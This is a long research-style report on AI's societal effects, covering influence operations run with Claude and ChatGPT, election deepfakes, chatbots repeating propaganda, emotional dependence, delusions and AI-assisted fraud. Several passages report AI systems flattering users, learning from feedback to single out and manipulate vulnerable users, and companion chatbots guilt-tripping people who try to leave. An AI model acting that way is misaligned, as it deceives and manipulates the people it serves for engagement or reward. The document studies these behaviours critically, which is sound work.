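### Plenty of articles, few readers

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. One ran about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The agency used Claude to write new articles and to slant real ones, and sometimes had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences. More than 300 fake accounts on X promoted the articles, but most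 of the articles drew little visible response from real people.

In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 fabricated stories for videos aimed at rural voters. Someone could have written 300 false stories without AI, given enough time. Another operation produced nearly 9,000 articles in 20 languages, which would have required a team of writers and translators without AI, so AI probably saved much more work there. Anthropic did not measure the work saved in either case, because nobody ran the same operations without AI.

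In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI helps propagandists produce more content and translate it better but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way.

Nimmo had earlier devised the scale that Anthropic uses to rate these operations. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, argued that outsiders can't measure changes in opinion while an operation is under way, but can see whether its messages pass from one community to another. He called such a passage a breakout. The scale has six categories:

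| Category | How far the message has spread | Operations that Anthropic put there |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | Posts in Kenya written to look like ordinary citizens' opinions |
| Two | Breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out | The 70 fake news sites; a platform of fake accounts aimed at Malaysia; an Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Breaks out on several platforms | Iranian state-aligned propaganda; the fake news in Bangladesh; a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
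| Four | Reaches mainstream media | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

A high category means only that a message could have influenced many people. Nimmo gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that secretly called two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston in May 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, but when analysts learned of the operation in 2017, many of them, including Nimmo, assumed that it had succeeded.

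Some of Anthropic's ratings look too high by Nimmo's definitions. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Posting on several platforms without spreading further fits Category Two. The Iranian operators worked for or with three state propaganda institutions. They paid for promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels, and channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared their material. Nimmo counts only organic spread to new communities, so paid posts and sharing among existing supporters are weak evidence of a breakout.

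The Malaysian case shows why raw numbers can mislead. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X and used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its records credited one official's account with millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Such views might make a politician look popular even though they don't come from voters.

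Russian state media already had the audience that these networks lacked. Four people used Claude to do editorial work for outlets that included Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Anthropic did not assign this case a category. The items it matched to Claude ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that, according to outside investigators, the Wagner mercenary group created in 2017. In both cases AI helped an organisation fill its schedule, but the audience already existed, so the outlets' reach is weak evidence of how much AI added.

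### Borrowed audiences and unseen operations

In 2024 OpenAI reported on several influence operations that had used its models, none of which got beyond Category Two, according to The Decoder. Some more recent operators have tried to reach existing audiences instead of building their own.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the best example, from October 2026. OpenAI found that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters. The operatives then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. If those outlets count as mainstream media, the operation reached Category Four. It is also some of the best evidence that AI can help with distribution, because the writing was convincing enough to get past editors. But stories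 in small outlets may have had few readers.

Other operators relied on other people's reputations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. Fortune (2026) found that its website listed scholars who had died before the institute was founded, and that one listed author had not known the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a genuine think tank. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States.

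The Breakout Scale can underrate operations that target a few people. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement impersonated a real activist. They had Claude study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonators also sent a made-up news story to more than 30 people. Anthropic rated the wider operation as Category Two, but a message from a trusted friend may be more persuasive than an article that thousands of strangers scroll past. The interview in Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* had raised the possibility that AI would make fake personas more responsive, and this case is an early example.

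Critics of the reassuring view also point out that companies can report only the operations they catch, and that Anthropic can't see what happens to those operations' content once it leaves Claude. Banned operators can come back or switch to other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts tied to a Russian operation it had exposed a year earlier, and found that the operators had been using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

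Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show how many people they would have reached otherwise. But the company chose its most notable cases, and even those mostly failed to attract real people.

The content of an operation that reached millions of people would be hard to hide, but its origin could stay hidden for a long time. The origin of the Houston rallies stayed hidden for nearly 18 months. The public record is therefore better evidence against a huge, unnoticed flood of AI propaganda than against a successful operation that people have mistaken for ordinary politics.

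### The case that fears about 2024 were overblown

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collected what researchers had found about AI in the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote. AI-made falsehoods turned out to be a small part of the total:

| Where | What researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24, or about 1% |
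| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in both elections | 11 cases |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during the elections | Less than 1% |

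These figures include only what fact-checkers and researchers noticed, so they may omit convincing fakes. They also give a viral recording the same weight as a post that nobody read. But counts from different countries, made using different methods, are all low.

Simon and Altay offer several reasons, one of which is that voters are hard to persuade with any technology. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

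Simon and Altay argue that AI-generated content had to compete for voters' attention in a year when campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the American elections. They also argue that a lack of supply never limited how much misinformation people consumed. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to look for it because it fits what they already think, so making more won't necessarily increase demand.

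A falsehood also doesn't have to look realistic. A real photograph with a false caption often convinces people who want to believe it, and politicians can simply lie. Simon and Altay add that people judge a video partly by who shares it. A shaky phone video from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger.

The argument about trusted sources is weaker now that the Iranian operatives have got their stories into real outlets. The field experiments are also an imperfect guide to chatbots, because chatbots have changed opinions more than adverts do. However, few people start political conversations with them.

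The most disputed deepfake of the period was a recording that went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. In it, the leader of a pro-European party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to one friendlier to Russia. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling explain both the result and the recording's popularity. They may be right, but those conditions don't rule out an effect from the recording too. The parties finished about five percentage points apart, so to change which came first, the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from one to the other. That would be a very large effect for a single clip.

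Critics reply that even tiny effects can decide close elections. Suppose that 50 races have results spread evenly between a ten-point win for one party and a ten-point win for the other. If disinformation makes 0.1% of voters switch towards the same party everywhere, every gap moves by 0.2 points, and the expected number of races that change hands is

50 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.5.

Even an effect as small as half a seat could matter in an evenly divided legislature. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as polling errors. That is reasonable for large effects, but measuring one party's support to within 0.1 points would require a perfect random sample of almost a million people. Simon and Altay accept this limit, writing that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

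The same arithmetic applies to anything else that moves a few votes, such as bad weather or a television advert. It shows that a small effect could matter, but does not show that AI had one. AI is also more likely to change a result if one side uses it much more than the other, as happened in 2026.

### From Moldova to the American midterms

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated one another's stories, which made the claims look independently confirmed. Sandu's party kept its majority. A few days before Ireland's presidential election the following month, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with more than 60% of the vote.

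The targets of these campaigns won, which shows that a late deepfake or a state-backed smear is not enough to defeat a candidate with a comfortable lead. Connolly or Sandu's party might still have done slightly better without the fakes.

AI-made campaign material became far more common in the American midterms of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project called its estimate almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

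This was a huge increase, though $137 million is still less than 1% of what campaigns and their supporters spent on the 2024 elections. The figure also measures spending rather than views or votes. Unlike the operators of fake news sites, campaigns could buy an audience, so reaching people was much easier for them. It was still uncertain whether those people would believe what they saw or change their behaviour.

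Some of the adverts showed events that never happened. One depicted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards with the words "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Much of the material did not disclose that AI had made it. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal law regulates the use of AI in political adverts.

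Republican campaigns and allied groups had made more than 80% of the AI-generated adverts in the midterms, according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). In Texas, a conservative non-profit released several about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that these adverts distorted his words and positions.

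Talarico won, and Republicans suffered heavy losses in many other races. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. The losses are evidence against the idea that AI adverts can rescue a party in a bad year. But they don't show that the adverts had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Campaigns may also have used the most aggressive adverts in the races that worried them most, which would make the adverts look less effective than they were.

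A better test would compare AI adverts with ordinary attack adverts, since campaigns would otherwise buy those. Researchers could show each version to randomly chosen voters and ask them about the candidates. If a fake scene of Talarico persuades no more people than an actor reading the same distorted quotation, AI has made the advert cheaper but not more harmful. Researchers could also randomly choose which areas see a campaign's adverts and compare the votes, although they would need many areas to detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point.

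Disinformation can affect more than how people vote. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. He said AI has supported some of the false conspiracy theories behind these threats. Americans were threatening election officials over false claims of fraud before ChatGPT existed, so AI's contribution is hard to separate from what politicians and influencers were already doing.

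### Doubt about what is real

Deepfakes might do harm even if nobody believes them, by making people doubt true recordings. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts were worried about this before the midterms.

Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real media from fake, whether they had seen a deepfake or a genuine video. The experiment used one short clip and had no follow-up, so the effect may have been a brief reaction to surprise.

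Simon and Altay found little evidence outside the laboratory that AI had led to widespread doubt about all information. Trust in news also depends on party loyalty, habit and how news organisations behave, so AI's effect is hard to isolate. Simon and Altay suggest that people who become suspicious of unfamiliar sources may rely more on the ones they already trust. That would protect established broadcasters, but it could also make people more loyal to a partisan influencer. Warnings about AI may themselves reduce trust in elections.

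General suspicion also helps politicians dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI. Many people had filmed the same crowd, so journalists could quickly disprove the claim. A secret recording of a private conversation would be much harder to confirm.

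Simon and Altay cite five survey experiments by Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that the tactic can succeed. More than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the report as misinformation. These false denials increased support for the politician when the report was written, and worked better than an apology or silence. They were largely ineffective against video and did not reduce general trust in the media.

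The result for video is reassuring, but participants took part before realistic AI video was common. People who have since seen many convincing fakes may find a politician's denial more plausible. Repeating the experiment now could test this. Even if the tactic works better today, politicians could blame bias or bad editing long before AI, so only the extra support they gain by blaming AI instead would count as harm from the technology.

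Chatbots are not yet a good way to settle disputes over whether a recording is genuine. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot may therefore get a confident wrong answer, which could help both a forger and a politician who wants to dismiss a real recording as fake.

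### Falsehoods in chatbot answers

Propagandists could also reach voters through chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so someone who publishes many false articles online may get a chatbot to repeat them, even if no person reads them. A network of fake news sites could therefore have more influence than its visitor numbers suggest, although Anthropic did not report that chatbots had picked up stories from the sites it exposed.

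Tests of how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation have given very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

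Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were worded as if the false claim were true or asked the chatbot to write an article about it. Such prompts show how a model responds to pressure but exaggerate how much false information an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots tended to cite Pravda sites on obscure subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. They concluded that gaps in the available information explained the problem better than successful manipulation of the models. A propagandist could still exploit such a gap, for instance by inventing a scandal about a little-known local candidate.

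Well-known falsehoods are a smaller problem. In 2026, the Brennan Center asked chatbots about common election myths, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently disputed them. Reliable sources have debunked those myths many times, so the result does not show how a chatbot would handle a new claim on the day before an election.

Chatbots also make mistakes without anyone planting false information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, and accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

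The harm such errors could do depends on how many people ask. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, 0.4% to 0.6% of adults, or 1.1 to 1.7 million people, would have received a wrong answer. Far fewer would have missed a vote as a result, because many errors are minor, people can check other sources, and some of those who asked were never going to vote.

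The 8% figure may understate the audience, since people also see AI summaries at the top of search results without opening a chatbot. About two in five voters surveyed by a political consultants' foundation had already received election details from such a summary, Xinhua reported. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. Simon and Altay argue that people already deal with errors from friends and colleagues without changing their politics. Unlike a mistaken friend, though, a popular AI system can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

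Political groups have begun studying chatbots' answers. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a service that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to influence them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most often. Trying to get accurate information into a chatbot's answers is ordinary campaigning, but a campaign could also use knowledge of the models' sources to place false stories where they would do the most damage.

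## Emotional dependence, delusion and fraud among adults

When Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 33% said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, not an app designed for companionship.

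A company could deliberately manipulate users by building a chatbot to keep them talking for as long as possible. Manipulation could also be a side effect of training, if a developer rewards answers that users like and users like flattery. Criminals can also use ordinary AI tools to deceive people. Researchers can test chatbots for flattery and pressure, but they struggle to measure the resulting harm. Fraud victims know how much money they lost, but they often can't tell whether AI was involved.

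### How chatbots learn to flatter

In the later stages of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to give more answers like those that scored well. If the scores depend partly on what users like, the model can learn to agree with people and praise them whether or not they deserve it. Researchers call this sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI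 had no specific test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy, although it did choose to trust users' approval over its testers' doubts.

Such training could also produce a model that manipulates only a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The experiment shows that the problem can arise, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show that it has arisen in a commercial chatbot.

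Ordinary flattery is common in commercial models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time.

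Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more balanced one. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering model were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

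In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that gave customers the chatbot they preferred would therefore often give them the flattering one.

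### Apps that discourage people from leaving

Companies that make companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, have a clearer motive to retain users, because many earn money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), examined what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye.

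The "real farewells" in the paper's abstract came from simulated users. The researchers had GPT-4o play a person, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, and two people classified the replies. Manipulative tactics included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something worth staying for, and pretending to hold the user back physically.

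| App | Farewells that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and 31% with it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, still uses the higher figure, giving it as over one-third.

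People also often leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, one from Flourish and two from other chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. If users of the five apps that applied pressure said goodbye as often, they would encounter that pressure in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, who say goodbye more often.

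To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random for each person. After a polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite goodbye did, for 42 to 63 seconds.

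Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people replied politely, 31% carried on out of curiosity and 15% reacted negatively. So the tactics do override what people want, but the experiment measured an extra minute or so on a single occasion, not dependence. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that used these tactics could lose customers.

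Flourish's different results show that such replies are avoidable, but not that the other companies planned them. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a clingy reply to a goodbye without being instructed to, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai themselves. Internal documents or training data could show whether a company intended the pressure.

Companion apps also don't seem to be unusually habit-forming for everyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

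### A month with ChatGPT

The trial most often cited on emotional dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

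The differences between the randomised groups were small. People who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but also less dependent.

The finding that drew more concern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the problem but can't account for, for example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then felt lonelier and chatted more. If loneliness causes heavy use, a limit on daily use would take away a comfort without curing the loneliness.

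The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain the drop.

Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers adjusted it for time spent chatting. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed averaged 4.4 minutes. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore an unusually keen user, while someone who spoke for six minutes was a typical one. The adjustment compares these two people with each other, which partly undoes the random assignment.

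Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a larger trial in which they adjusted a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder by precise amounts. The 2,028 adults from their survey each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and wanted more AI companionship in future.

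Across all versions, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over the month but became sadder about parting from it, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming. A warm chatbot produced one more case for every 23 people than a cold one. Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot produced one more case for every 11 people than political conversations with a cold one. If the one-in-11 ratio held for the roughly 2.2 million British adults (4%) who use AI for companionship daily, about 200,000 more of them would show this pattern.

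However, this pattern is a change in two sets of ratings, not a disorder. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either side of zero. That is strong evidence that a month with a warm chatbot is no worse for the average person than a month with a cold one. It doesn't show that either kind of chatbot is harmless for people who are already unwell, or over several years of use.

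### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Whether a chatbot appears to help lonely people depends heavily on what it is compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved people's mood more than the journal did, and the researchers warned against concluding that it was harmful. They noted that students have plenty of people to meet, so a chatbot might do more for someone who is housebound.

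Some studies have found larger benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to attachment, cites two that found chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting drop in distress after one session with a chatbot designed to help people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. The study's comparison group only filled in questionnaires, so part of the benefit might have come from receiving any kind of attention. A single session with a clear purpose is also very different from an open-ended relationship with a chatbot.

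In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, but their general wellbeing did not measurably change.

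These participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. So AI may make people slightly lonelier just by removing reasons to talk to someone, even without flattery or emotional attachment. Heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping, which is some evidence against the idea that long hours with a chatbot cause loneliness.

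The result is fragile, though. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a much larger bonus. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after weighting the data to correct for this, but weighting can correct only for measured differences. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable.

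In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with various chatbots or used none. Those with a flattering chatbot rated their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The researchers explain the lower ratings by saying that the flattering chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, so their friends seemed less special.

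Longer studies have had to rely on observation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people may have turned to the app because their social lives were getting worse.

### Delusions and suicidal crises

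An average can hide severe harm to a few people, and the most serious reports concern users who became delusional or suicidal. Psychiatrists have described some of these cases in detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, so the chatbot was at most a contributor.

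*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He was already in treatment when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot therefore can't have caused his first symptoms, but it might have helped prolong them.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a person's existing vulnerability combines with a model's flattery and its tendency to make things up. On this account, when someone suspects a conspiracy, the model agrees and invents evidence, which leads to a wilder suspicion and more agreement. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, points out that patients have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages. Chatbots differ from radio and television because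 they do reply to each person individually.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can show what such conversations look like but not how common they are. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people to test newer models and found that the models still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

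*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports on cases in a large American health provider's records in which a chatbot seemed to have made psychosis worse. The records showed such cases in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700, most often during a first episode. Doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient mentions it, so the true share could be much higher.

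The same study found many cases after the release of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI later had to make less flattering. The timing suggests that the model may have contributed, but more people were using chatbots by then, and press coverage may have prompted doctors to ask about chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

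Some families and former users have gone to court. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) lists an Associated Press report from November 2025 on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions. Six of the seven concerned adults. Lawsuits can provide valuable evidence by making chat logs and company documents public, but a complaint presents one side's case. A court would also rule on whether the company was legally responsible for what happened to one person, not on how many people chatbots harm.

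The largest numbers are still OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The clinicians who helped judge the model's replies to such users agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A share like this fits a chatbot that causes crises, one that prevents them and one that does neither. Out of 100,000 users, 150 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and the chatbot's effect depends on how many would have done so without it:

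| In crisis without the chatbot | In crisis with it | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 150 | 20 more crises |
| 150 | 150 | None |
| 170 | 150 | 20 fewer crises |

All three rows produce OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. The last row is plausible, since some research suggests that chatbots can ease suicidal thoughts. General surveys can't fill in the first column either. Around 1.5% of American adults report making a suicide plan in a given year, but the weekly share depends on how long each crisis lasts and how many people tell a chatbot about it.

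A better test would compare similar users who received different versions of a model. Companies already run such comparisons before a launch, and could count crises as well as thumbs-up ratings. Severe crises are so rare that the comparisons would need to include very large numbers of users. The figures do show how many people in distress a company might reach, which is a strong reason to make the answers safe. OpenAI said that, by its own measure, a model update had cut unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%.

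### Fraud, where the losses are on record

Harm is much less in doubt in cases of fraud than in most claims about emotional dependence. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, who looked like senior colleagues, were deepfakes. The loss was measured and AI was central to the deception, so the case counts as a documented effect of AI.

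Fraud also needs to persuade fewer people than propaganda does, since a fraudster who contacts 10,000 people can profit from a single reply. AI lets one person hold many convincing conversations at once, in languages they don't speak. In the charity experiment, a chatbot raised donations three times as much as professional fundraisers did. This suggests that AI can also persuade people to give money, although the sums were under £1 and the cause was genuine.

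The total cost is much harder to establish. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, but that figure covers all internet crime, whether or not it involved AI. Official statistics rely on victims' reports, and a victim who heard a relative's voice on the phone may not know whether it was an AI clone, a human impersonator or a voice distorted by a bad line. A written message usually contains no reliable sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Investigators can be more confident if they have a recording, a seized computer or an AI company's records of the criminal's account, but in most cases they have none of these.

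Even a perfect count of AI-assisted scams would not measure the harm AI added. Suppose criminals used AI in scams that took $100 million, but would have stolen $70 million of it anyway with ordinary emails and phone calls. AI would then have added $30 million in losses. An actual count would also leave out victims who were too embarrassed to report a loss, and might include people who blamed AI for a trick played by a human.

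Investigators could better estimate AI's share of reported scams by thoroughly examining a random sample of them instead of relying on victims' guesses. To estimate the losses AI added, they would also need to know how many people criminals contacted with and without AI, and how many in each group paid.

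## Children and teenagers who use chatbots

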